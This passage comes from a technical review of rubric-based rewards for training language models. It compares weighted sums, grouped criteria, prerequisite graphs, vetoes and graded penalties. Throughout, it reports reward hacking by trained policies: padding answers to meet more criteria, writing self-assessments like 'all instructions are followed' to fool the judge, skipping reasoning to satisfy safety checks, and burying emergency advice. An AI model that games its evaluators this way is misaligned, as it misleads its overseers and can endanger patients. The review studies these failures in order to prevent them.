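The panel is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that doesn't require it. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less probable those responses became when the rubric was removed. This *self-internalization gap* narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. The gap tracked the panel's scores closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, it stopped narrowing at about the time the panel's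 scores peaked, while the training judge's scores kept climbing. Stopping training at that point is a version of Holmstrom's second route, a weaker incentive. But the gap measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it cannot show that the rubric is incomplete.

### The same judges, with and without the list

The central experiment compares the final responses of the medical policy trained with the strong judge to those of the untrained model. A panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when the rubric was withheld. This reversal is unlikely to have happened because the policy fooled the judge, since the panel applied the rubric itself in the first comparison.

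The judges without a rubric also rated each response from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

In science, the overall rating fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge but only 0.31 with the strong one. Even with the strong judge, the trained policy won 37.6% of comparisons with the policy before training.

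Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the cause in the rubrics. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that presence criteria held 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. Criteria that called for specific facts made up about half of the total weight. Over training, responses met more of the presence criteria (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the absence criteria (49.6%, down from 51.6%). At those weights, the presence gain adds about 13 points to a score out of 100 and the absence loss subtracts only about 0.2, so the reward did very little to discourage the decline.

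The fastest-growing group was safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor. The share of these criteria that responses met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, but the safety rating did not rise. The average response grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The policy met more criteria by saying more, and every added claim was another chance to be wrong. This differs a little from the case of the worker with ten hours, because the policy did not run out of time for accuracy.

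HealthBench allows a rough check because its physicians wrote more items about errors, and absence criteria hold 22.5% of its weight. The reversal was much milder on its prompts. Among prompts where neither panel verdict was a tie, most judges preferred the trained policy on 68% with the rubric and the untrained model on 57% without it. The overall rating fell by only 0.24. One would expect these results if the imbalance matters, but the two sets of prompts also differ in other ways.

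Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They ran each setting once, so it is unknown how much the results would vary between runs. Language models made all the judgments. The panel's verdicts on single criteria match those of human experts about as well as experts match one another, but no doctor compared the trained and untrained responses overall. The evidence on the cause is also correlational, since they never rebalanced a rubric and trained again. A rival explanation is that the problem comes from how the criteria are added up rather than from the list itself.

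The instructions for the judges without a rubric may also have penalized length. They said that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer, and they tied the correctness rating to the number of false claims, however long the response. A response almost three times as long would lose marks even if it were equally accurate sentence by sentence. The claim counts suggest that something like this happened. Among responses to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria made more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false ones (0.20), but the share of claims that were false showed no relationship (−0.01). So "less factually correct" may mostly mean "longer" here, although a patient who reads two false claims instead of one is still worse off.

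Rubric training doesn't always end this way. Physicians clearly preferred the medical agent that Liévin and colleagues trained, but its large deductions for errors can't fully explain that preference, because it was also a far stronger model and its criteria were mostly graded.

### Writing down the known tricks

The obvious fix for a checklist that is too short is to add more items. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that this should help, because gaming often arises when a reward combines too much into one number, and explicit criteria narrow the loopholes.

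He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, tried the simplest version at Meta. Early in their training runs, a Llama 4 Maverick policy began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the judge into passing them. They added two criteria to every prompt, one requiring a response without artifacts such as long self-evaluation and the other requiring a complete last sentence.

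Their example is a request for five number jokes for a kindergarten class. Without the two criteria, the policy followed most jokes with a note on which requirements the joke met, then revised a joke, printed the whole set again, and was starting another copy when the text broke off. With the criteria, it wrote five jokes and stopped. The new criteria eliminated the notes and repetition but did not improve the jokes, which are still poor. In one, the number 7 goes to a fruit salad bar because it wants to count strawberries.

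He and colleagues say that the two criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they support this with sample responses and give no counts. They used an all-or-nothing reward, so a response that failed either criterion earned nothing. Under a weighted sum, it would have lost only that criterion's share of the points.

### Finding criteria during training

He and colleagues had to notice the trick themselves. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* automates this kind of detection. At each training step, a language model compares eight pairs of responses to a prompt, each with one response from the current policy and one from an earlier version. It looks for differences that the rubric does not cover, including signs of gaming, and turns them into new weighted criteria. Merging duplicates leaves about eight criteria, which are added to the human-written rubric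 before the policy updates.

The paper supports the idea with a bound. Suppose true quality is itself a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, some on the list and some missing. Let g_U be the direction in which training on true quality would push the policy, g_R the direction in which the rubric pushes it, and w_I the weights of the missing criteria. Then

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\cdot\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

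The square root measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters, and the last term adds up the sizes of the missing weights. Adding a true criterion therefore lowers the bound on how far training can go wrong. But the bound assumes that quality is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria. Anyone who rejects that assumption, for example because they think errors come in degrees, has no reason to accept the bound.

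The table gives win rates for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The adjusted column corrects for the tendency of judges to favor longer answers.

| Training reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human-written rubric | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Rubric plus fixed general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Rubric plus criteria from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
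| Rubric plus criteria from pairs | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Comparing pairs worked best, with a gain of 8.6 points over the human rubric alone in the first column. Adjusting for length reduces that gain to 2.4 points and nearly eliminates the lead over a fixed set of general criteria. (A variant that compares against the original model did slightly better, at 31.5.) The adjustment also eliminates the human rubric's own gain of 16 points. Much of what the models learned from these rewards was apparently to write more, which is also what Mahmoud and colleagues found.

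The method may not correct the imbalance either, because its instructions call for only positive weights. An author can still write a criterion that rewards the absence of a flaw, and one elicited item rewards a response for avoiding "over-enumeration". But criteria against gaming made up only 7.69% of the samples that the paper grouped by theme.

### Penalties on top of a reward model

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, divide the work differently. They argue that some of what makes a good counseling session or short story resists being written down, so they leave it to a reward model. The written list contains only faults:

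$$r = r_{\text{RM}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of listed faults the response shows})$$

The list of penalties starts empty. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to reward, and proposes at most one new penalty. A smaller model checks every response against the current list. A penalty lapses once the policy stops triggering it.

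In the counseling task, this process found 20 faults in 200 steps, including asking several questions at once and explaining the science behind an exercise when the patient hadn't asked. On MindEval, which rates simulated counseling sessions from 1 to 6, training on the reward model alone peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. With the penalties, the score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. Two other judge models gave the same ordering. Creative writing showed a similar pattern, and after training without penalties, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

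The penalties did not eliminate the most common habits, which persisted at low rates until the end. Baldo and colleagues also tried to fix the reward model by retraining it on about 15,000 new pairs in which the rejected response showed a known fault. The policy exploited the retrained model too, mostly in new ways. This is good evidence that nobody can list the faults in advance. It is also fairly encouraging, because a list that is updated as the policy changes only has to contain the policy's current faults.

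### Criteria written for intent

The remaining approach is to write better criteria from the start. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts do this at Surge AI, which supplies human-written training data, including data for Meta's *AdvancedIF*. In one example, a user asks for help with their Spanish but fluently summarizes an economics article they are reading in Spanish. A literal rubric would reward lists of beginner vocabulary. To avoid this, the experts first read several model responses, then restate in their own words what the user wants and why, and write the criteria from that restatement.

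Authors also test each criterion on the judge. An author grades a response by hand and checks that the judge agrees, then edits the response so that the correct verdict changes and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge marked "his heart" as a violation, so the author rewrote the criterion to specify repeated stressed consonant sounds.

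Training a 4-billion-parameter model on about 900 such prompts raised the share of criteria it met on unseen prompts from 57.9% to 73.4%. Scores also rose on two outside tests, from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge, which tests long conversations. These substantial gains are evidence that rubric training teaches more than the rubric. But the outside tests also score responses against lists of requirements, so they would not detect the losses in conciseness and relevance that Mahmoud and colleagues measured. Mehta and colleagues read sample responses to look for gaming and found no systematic decline.

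The experiment had only one training run and no comparison with literal criteria for the same prompts, so it is unknown how much writing the criteria for intent contributed to the gains. The reward formula also has a separate term for penalties, but it was set to zero, so the gains are little evidence of whether penalties work.

### One more fixed flag

Critics of yes-or-no scoring object that a penalty added as a repair is another flag with another fixed weight, which the policy can work around as it did the others. For example, in *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, the policy could skip its written reasoning as a shortcut to meeting the safety criteria, so the reward subtracts 0.6 when the reasoning is empty. Under that formula, one word of reasoning avoids the whole deduction.

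The flags also don't measure severity. Under Baldo and colleagues' formula, a counselor loses 0.5 for opening with filler such as "Okay, so" and the same amount for telling patients what they have realized before they have said it.

For habits like these, the objection is correct but not very damaging. A habit does harm by appearing in most responses, so a flat penalty that makes it rare solves most of the problem. Updating the list also partly answers the complaint about workarounds, since any workaround that becomes common is added to the list.

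The objection is much stronger for rare, serious errors. Each reading covers two responses to each of 16 sampled prompts, and Baldo and colleagues accept a new penalty only if the fault appears for at least two of those prompts. A fault that occurs at random in 1% of responses has about a 4% chance of meeting that condition in one reading and about an 80% chance over the 40 readings in a full run. For a fault in 0.1% of responses, the chance over a full run is about 2%. A tenfold overdose that occurs once in a thousand conversations would almost certainly never be added to the checklist this way, so someone has to think of it in advance.

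Even a fault on the checklist may carry too small a penalty. If a rubric gives 5 points for each of 30 facts and 5 for avoiding padding, a padded answer loses as many points as an answer that misses one fact. The policy picks up extra facts by padding, so padding raises its score once it adds two.

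## The view that adding up the points is the fault

The rubric in that example included an item against padding, but padding still raised the score. Some critics conclude that the fault is in adding up the points, and that a longer or better list would have the same fault. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a September 2026 paper, makes the fullest case for this view. Its main experiments keep the criteria and change how they are converted into a score.

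### The same price for easy and hard criteria

The argument starts from the expected score, which, leaving clipping aside, is the usual weighted sum with each flag replaced by the probability that the policy meets that criterion. Meeting a criterion one percentage point more often therefore adds the same amount to the expected score, however hard that improvement was to achieve. If a correct triage decision and a reminder to drink fluids have equal weights, they earn equal credit. But triage takes clinical reasoning that a small model often gets wrong, while almost any language model can write the reminder, so the rational way to raise the score is to target the criteria that are easiest to meet.

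The paper acknowledges that this argument is about the score and doesn't prove anything about the training algorithm. A criterion that every response already meets gives the policy nothing to learn from, so the argument applies only to easy criteria that responses meet some of the time. A medical rubric with 30 items has plenty of these.

The argument does make a prediction that needs no training to check. The paper took an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them in ways that mimic what trained policies do, and recorded how the score changed on a scale of 100:

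- naming a specific checklist item without analyzing it: +7.3
- naming only the general topic: −0.4
- recommending a risky test that the patient does not need: +0.3
- deleting the key recommendation: −0.9
- rewording the answer without changing its meaning: +1.1

The last edit indicates how noisy the scores are. An answer could lose its most important advice, gain one unexplained medical term, and score about six points higher. Adding correct, relevant material that nobody had asked for raised the score by 22.7 points, three times as much as naming an item. The formula therefore rewards real elaboration even more than empty mentions, and both make answers longer.

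Compensation is a fault only if meeting some criteria cannot make up for failing others. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* assumes the opposite by defining the correct ranking of two responses by the number of criteria each one meets. By that standard, reply B, with its four minor items, rightly beats reply A. Research that starts from this definition can find faults in a judge's scores, but it cannot detect compensation.

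### Higher coverage and worse decisions

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on medical prompts and rubrics from RubricHub. It ran the training three times with different random seeds. One model judged the responses during training, and another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged the results.

Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. With an 8-billion-parameter model, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. In a repeat of the 4-billion-parameter runs, appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps and ended at 23.8.

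The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When the entire test message was "My baby has a fever," the trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion requires that the emergency referral not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. In another case, the advice to call 911 first appeared after more than 2,000 characters.

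Judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model in medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 66% of the comparisons it decided and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. But the size of the loss depends heavily on the judge. Appropriateness fell by 8 points instead of 28 when the judge was a model from the same family as the training judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with physicians nearly as well as they agree with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a standard measure), but clearly less well on criteria about how complex a response should be (0.45 against 0.57). That weakness matters because the trained answers are so long.

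### Grouping the criteria

The paper's remedy, ProRubric, changes the unit that earns credit. Before training, a language model reads each prompt's rubric and sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns the combined weight of its criteria only if the response complies with all of them. Write q = 1 for a criterion that the response complies with, either by meeting a requirement or by avoiding an error, and W for a group's combined weight. The score is then

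$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_{k} W_k \prod_{i \in \text{group } k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description that ends in a failure clause. In one training prompt, a patient reports neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points, and ProRubric turns them into four groups:

| Group | Points | The response fails the group if it... |
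|---|---|---|
| Recognizing an emergency | 59 | does not recommend urgent evaluation, does not tell the patient to avoid food and drink, or presents the situation as non-urgent |
| Possible causes | 118 | gives only harmless explanations, does not explain how the two pains could be linked, or states a definite diagnosis |
| Expected tests | 36 | does not outline the tests, or omits CT scans of both areas |
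| Clear communication | 20 | uses unexplained jargon, or ends without a safety summary |

The example also shows two weaknesses in ProRubric. First, a response that sends the patient straight to hospital but doesn't mention food and drink loses all 59 points for recognizing an emergency, the same as one that tells the patient to rest at home. Second, ProRubric leaves fewer units that can compensate for one another but, as noted in the paper, does not eliminate compensation, because the groups' points are still added together. A response that passes every group except the emergency group scores 174/233, or 0.75, while one that passes only the emergency and communication groups scores 79/233, or 0.34.

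The incentives within a group change a good deal. If a policy meets three 1-point criteria independently, with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, its expected score under a sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 2.0 points. The marginal value of a criterion is the rate at which the expected score rises with the probability of meeting it, and here it is 1 for all three.

Under the all-or-nothing rule, the group is worth 3 points and the expected score is 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 0.49. The marginal value of a criterion is now 3 times the product of the other two probabilities:

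$$\text{easy: } 3 \times 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.54 \qquad\qquad \text{hard: } 3 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 2.43$$

The hard criterion is now worth 4.5 times as much as an easy one, which is the ratio of the easy criterion's probability of being met (0.9) to the hard one's (0.2). The criterion that responses most often fail to meet is therefore worth the most.

The incentive is useful only if the policy sometimes succeeds. With these probabilities, there is a 76% chance that at least one of eight sampled responses completes the group, which gives GRPO a difference to learn from. If the policy met the hard criterion only 1% of the time, the criterion's marginal value would still be 2.43, but that chance would fall to 6%.

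The edit test gives mixed support for the design. Grouping the criteria without rewording them eliminated the gain from naming an item (−0.3 instead of +7.3), and the needless test lowered the score by 5.8 points under ProRubric. But deleting the key recommendation, the omission at the center of the paper's argument, still lowered the score by only 0.8 points with plain grouping and 2.2 with ProRubric. One possible reason is that many of the untrained answers already failed the relevant group and had no credit left to lose.

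### The controls

ProRubric changes several things at once, so the paper compares a series of trained variants to find out which change matters. All figures are for the 4B medical model, averaged over three runs.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
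| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, scored as one list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with graded credit per group | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with one single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, reweighted | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |

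Every reward that made the judge consider criteria together scored between 34.5 and 36.9 on appropriateness, while the weighted sum scored between 25.3 and 27.1, whatever else changed. The gap was larger with the 8B model, where scoring the criteria as one list reached 47.6, ProRubric 45.8 and the weighted sum 29.5.

The graded variant, in which each group earned zero, one, two or three thirds of its points, did as well as the all-or-nothing version, so strictness does not explain the improvement. A single rating from 1 to 10 for the whole list, the method that did best for Gunjal and colleagues, also did as well. The paper therefore claims only that scoring each criterion alone and adding the results is worse, not that an all-or-nothing rule is the better way to combine criteria. When all the criteria were merged into one group, about two thirds of the batches of responses to the same prompt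 received identical rewards and so provided no training signal.

Length is harder to rule out as a cause. Halving the limit on response length made answers 42% shorter and hardly changed appropriateness, but they were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. The graded variant is better evidence, because its answers were almost as long as those from the weighted sum but scored 10 points higher. Length therefore cannot explain the difference between those two rewards, though it may still explain much of why both scored far below the untrained model.

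Another comparison varies the penalty for drifting from the original model. At a moderate penalty, ProRubric scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, while the weighted sum scored 27.9 and 27.7. A stronger penalty raised the weighted sum's appropriateness to 49.3, but only by preventing most of the learning, and its coverage was 28.4.

The reweighted version tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave formatting items and duplicates no weight, and subtracted a point for needless tests, but it did no better than the original. However, critical criteria made up only 13.5% of the list. If all the criteria had started with equal weights, tripling would have given the critical ones about 38% of the points, so the rest could still outweigh them. This control shows that a moderate change of weights fails, but it doesn't rule out that other weights would work.

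The data are unlikely to be the cause. In the paper, training the same model to imitate about 26,000 high-scoring answers released with RubricHub raised appropriateness to 66.3 and produced an overall HealthBench score about the same as ProRubric's. Each of those answers was the one a rubric scored highest out of six. Using rubric scores once to select answers therefore did not harm appropriateness, while optimizing the score for hundreds of steps did. However, the 8B version trained by imitation lost 12 points on GPQA-Diamond, where both rubric-trained policies gained about seven.

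### How much of the blame the sum deserves

Mahmoud and colleagues saw a similar reversal and attributed it to what the rubrics left out. If omissions were the whole explanation, rearranging the same criteria should not help, but it did. Training with the weighted sum lost 28.1 points of appropriateness. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of those points, and scoring them as one list recovered 10.7. This is good evidence against the strong version of the missing-criteria view, but more than 60% of the loss remains unexplained.

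The paper's appendix contains some of the best evidence for the other side. It reports a test in which every rubric gained one criterion, asking the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With the plain weighted sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did. With ProRubric, it raised the score from 36.8 to 43.1. The paper does not count the criterion as part of its method because the wording is close to what the test measures, which is fair when evaluating a method. But the results suggest that omitting criteria and adding up points each do damage, and that fixing one does not fix the other.

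The formula multiplies a separate verdict for each criterion, but in training the judge read a whole group of criteria and returned one verdict. Even the variant with unchanged wording therefore changed both how the criteria combine and how the judge reads them. A judge that considers eight criteria together may be more likely to detect that the important advice is buried. None of the controls isolated the arithmetic by multiplying separate verdicts.

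The results outside medicine add a further complication. For this comparison, the paper scored responses to 200 prompts in each field on four general criteria, such as whether they deal with the main request first and leave out unhelpful material.

| Field | Untrained | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
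| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

The dialogue results fit the theory, since grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about as much as ProRubric did. In science, grouping and whole-list scoring of the original criteria each recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. The paper attributes this to science criteria that call for real derivations, such as working out a threshold energy, which a judge struggles to assess when several are combined. If so, most of the gain in science came from rewriting the criteria, which is what people who blame the list would recommend.

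Writing is the hardest case for the theory to explain. The weighted sum rewarded unrequested material there almost as much as in medicine, yet appropriateness rose by 16 points. The paper doesn't explain why. Fixed weights are evidently not enough to cause a collapse. The rubrics also differ (7.5 criteria per question in science, 27 to 32 elsewhere), so four fields are too few to tell whether the subject or the structure of the rubric makes the difference.

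ProRubric's appropriateness score of 36.8 is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The paper calls this a trade-off, because the untrained model gives cautious answers that miss most of the requirements. Judges without a rubric disagreed about which was better. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric in about two thirds of the medical comparisons it decided, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model in 80%. Grouping can also lower scores when the goal is breadth. On ResearchQA, which rewards thorough coverage of the scientific literature, the 4B model scored 62.9 with the weighted sum and 61.1 with ProRubric.

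### Prerequisite graphs

ProRubric treats every criterion in a group as equally indispensable. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) model the relations between criteria in more detail. They object that a sum gives credit for a later step even when the step it depends on has failed. For instance, a response can earn points for using evidence well even when the evidence is false. A sum can also misapply penalties, such as by subtracting points for a missing medical caveat from a response that gave no medical advice.

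Their method, GEAR, starts with a language model that draws a graph for each rubric, with arrows from prerequisites to the criteria that depend on them. The judge gives each criterion a probability p of being met. GEAR then replaces it with an adjusted probability

$$\hat{q}_i = p_i \prod_{j} \left(\hat{q}_j + (1-\hat{q}_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\right)$$

where j runs over the prerequisites of criterion i, and λ is the share of credit that survives if the prerequisite fails. The default is 0.6 for a weak link, 0.2 for a strong link and 0 where the criterion does not apply at all without its prerequisite. The adjusted probabilities then go into an ordinary weighted sum.

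Suppose a 5-point criterion asks for advice on getting a child safely to hospital, and a strong link makes that criterion depend on a referral, meaning that the response tells the parent to go. The judge scores the transport advice at 0.9 and the referral at 0.1. A plain sum gives 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 points for the transport advice. GEAR multiplies that by 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, which leaves 1.26 points. A hard gate, which cancels all credit when a prerequisite fails, leaves no points.

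Lv and colleagues trained two models with each rule, using the same data, rubrics and judge, and ran each training three times. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 HealthBench conversations:

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 56.7 |
| Random links | 55.8 |
| Hard gate | 54.6 |
| GEAR with one strength for all links | 60.4 |
| GEAR | 62.9 |

The random graph control shows that discounting alone does not help and that the links have to make sense. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of responses, people preferred GEAR to the weighted sum in 72.9% of the pairs that were not ties. However, they were judging how well the responses fit the rubric, not whether the advice was medically correct. The study also has no counterpart to the appropriateness score.

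The hard gate did worse than the plain sum, which seems to conflict with ProRubric's success. Errors by the judge may explain the difference. If a judge wrongly rejects 9% of the criteria that a response meets, and the errors are independent, a flawless response passes all five criteria in a group only 62% of the time. ProRubric's judge gives one verdict per group, so errors do not compound across criteria. On hand-labeled cases, the hard gate kept only 23% of the credit that responses deserved, while GEAR kept 65%.

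A further experiment shows that the fault lies partly in the list of criteria and partly in the sum. Lv and colleagues wrote each prerequisite into the wording of the criteria that depend on it, then trained with a plain weighted sum. Averaged over both models and three benchmarks, the score rose from 66.5 to 70.2, while GEAR reached 73.3. Better wording achieved a little over half of GEAR's gain. Neither approach can supply a criterion missing from the list.

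A graph also leaves reply B's score unchanged unless someone draws the right arrows. Offering fluids and choosing light clothing do not logically depend on an emergency referral, so GEAR would normally still add their points.

### Vetoes

Many rubric authors intend some items to be decisive. In their prompt for generating rubrics, Gunjal and colleagues told the model that omitting an essential item invalidates the response, but their weighted sum doesn't enforce this. Under the sodium bicarbonate rubric, a response that omitted one essential item could still earn 4.3 of the 5.3 points, a score of 0.81. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) fixes this with a gate that counts additional criteria only once a response meets the essential ones.

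A veto goes further and lets one failure cancel the whole score. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the score by a yes-or-no verdict on each of its criteria against gaming, so violating any of them reduces it to zero. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, used vetoes in a system with more than 10,000 rubrics. Early in training, their policy learned to exploit particular criteria. They examined the responses with suspiciously high rewards, sorted the exploits into types and wrote a rubric to catch them. They report that this stopped the sudden jumps in reward and allowed longer training, but they do not measure the effect of the veto itself.

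*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a veto to a model that answers questions about images. Its rubrics list pitfalls, such as claiming to see an object that is not there. If the judge confirms that a response contains one, the response loses its credit for the final answer and every other criterion. Adding rubrics to a reward based only on the final answer raised the average on one set of benchmarks from 66.25 to as much as 68.04. Every rubric version included the veto, so the gain may have come from the other criteria. The design also depends on accurate rubrics. The judge sees the response and the criterion but not the image, so a pitfall that misdescribes the image can remove the credit for a correct answer.

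*Focal Reward* compared a veto with a weighted sum and found that the veto did worse. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The minimum rule scores a response mainly by the criterion it meets least well.

| Training reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 33.8 | 50.0 | 54.4 |
| Veto | 40.2 | 53.7 | 61.4 |
| Minimum rule | 40.6 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
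| Weighted sum, equal weights | 43.5 | 58.0 | 65.5 |
| Focal Reward, starting from equal weights | 45.7 | 60.0 | 67.9 |

The method in the last row addresses the complaint about fixed weights but still adds up the points. During training, it multiplies each weight by roughly (1 − P)², where P measures how fully the current high-scoring responses already satisfy the criterion, and then rescales the weights to keep their total constant. For three equal criteria with P at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the new weights are about 0.05, 0.05 and 2.91. This favors the hard criterion even more than the all-or-nothing rule does, while still giving partial credit. But the adjustment depends on how often responses fall short, not on how much a failure matters, so a trivial criterion that responses rarely meet gains weight just as a rarely met criterion about referral does.

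These benchmarks mostly measure general quality or coverage, and none isolates the decisive errors that a veto is meant to prevent. The choice of test can also favor all-or-nothing rewards. In a study by He and colleagues, a model trained with an all-or-nothing reward scored 58.1 on AdvancedIF, compared with 53.6 for one trained with a reward equal to the share of criteria met. AdvancedIF passes a response only if it meets every criterion.

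Vetoes also make each yes-or-no flag matter more. In the toddler example, a veto on a missing emergency referral would reduce reply B to zero and leave reply A at 0.38, as it should. A veto on wrong doses would reduce both C and D to zero, so reply C, whose dosing error is trivial, would score below reply B, which keeps the child at home and scores 0.62.

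## The view that the size of an error must count

A veto on wrong doses penalizes reply C unfairly because the flag doesn't record how large the error is. Some critics therefore blame the flag itself, and their main argument comes from the economics of crime.

### Marginal deterrence

Stigler (1970), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, considers why a state should not punish every offense as harshly as possible. Offenders respond to the expected punishment, which is roughly the penalty times the chance of receiving it. A $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction therefore deters about as much as a certain charge of $100, and raising the fine costs the state almost nothing. But offenders also choose how large an offense to commit. Stigler points out that a thief who would lose a hand for taking five dollars might as well take $5,000. The extra penalty for a larger offense provides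 *marginal deterrence*, and without it nothing discourages an offender from choosing the larger offense over the smaller one.

A flag with a fixed deduction has the same flaw. In the toddler example, the rubric subtracts 4 points for a wrong dose of fever medicine. Suppose the right dose is 5 mL and the reply is otherwise perfect. The table compares the fixed deduction with an invented graded one. The graded deduction is 4 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the advised dose and the right one.

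| Dose advised | Error | Fixed deduction | Score | Graded deduction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mL | none | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5.5 mL | 10% | 4 | 0.69 | 0.2 | 0.99 |
| 10 mL | twofold | 4 | 0.69 | 1.2 | 0.91 |
| 50 mL | tenfold | 4 | 0.69 | 4.0 | 0.69 |
| 100 mL | twentyfold | 4 | 0.69 | 5.2 | 0.60 |

The fixed deduction is the same for a twofold, tenfold or twentyfold overdose, so reducing the error from tenfold to twofold doesn't improve the score, although it might save the child's life.

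Suppose GRPO compares four such replies, three with a tenfold overdose and one with a twofold overdose. The fixed deduction gives them equal scores, so the policy learns nothing from them. The graded deduction gives the twofold reply an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58 each, so training moves toward the smaller error even though no reply is right. A scale half as steep would give the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The steepness matters only when the replies differ in other ways, such as whether they refer the child to hospital.

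The analogy with crime is imperfect because a larger theft brings the thief more money, while recommending a larger overdose doesn't raise a reply's score. The lack of marginal deterrence should therefore do the most harm where a larger error also raises the score. ResidencyRL's fixed deduction for invented findings could be such a case, because fuller notes may earn higher ratings even if more of their content is invented.

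Stigler also observes that the state pursues large crimes harder, so the chance of punishment rises with the size of the crime. Judges may also be more likely to catch large errors. If a judge misses half of all 10% dosing errors but catches every tenfold one, a fixed 4-point deduction has an expected value of 2 points for the small error and 4 for the large one, so it does deter large errors more. But errors that the judge always catches still get the same expected deduction whatever their size, and a twofold overdose may be as easy to catch as a tenfold one.

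### What a single cutoff hides

Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, gives the argument a mathematical form. Assume that a judge forms a hidden score S for how well a response meets a criterion, and reports "yes" if S is above a cutoff τ. Now multiply every score's distance from the cutoff by the same positive factor d:

$$S' = \tau + d\,(S - \tau)$$

Every score stays on the same side of the cutoff, so no verdict changes. With a cutoff of 0.6, setting d = 2 doubles each score's distance from the cutoff, so a response at 0.7 rises to 0.8 and one at 0.4 falls to 0.2. The failing response is now worse but receives the same reward.

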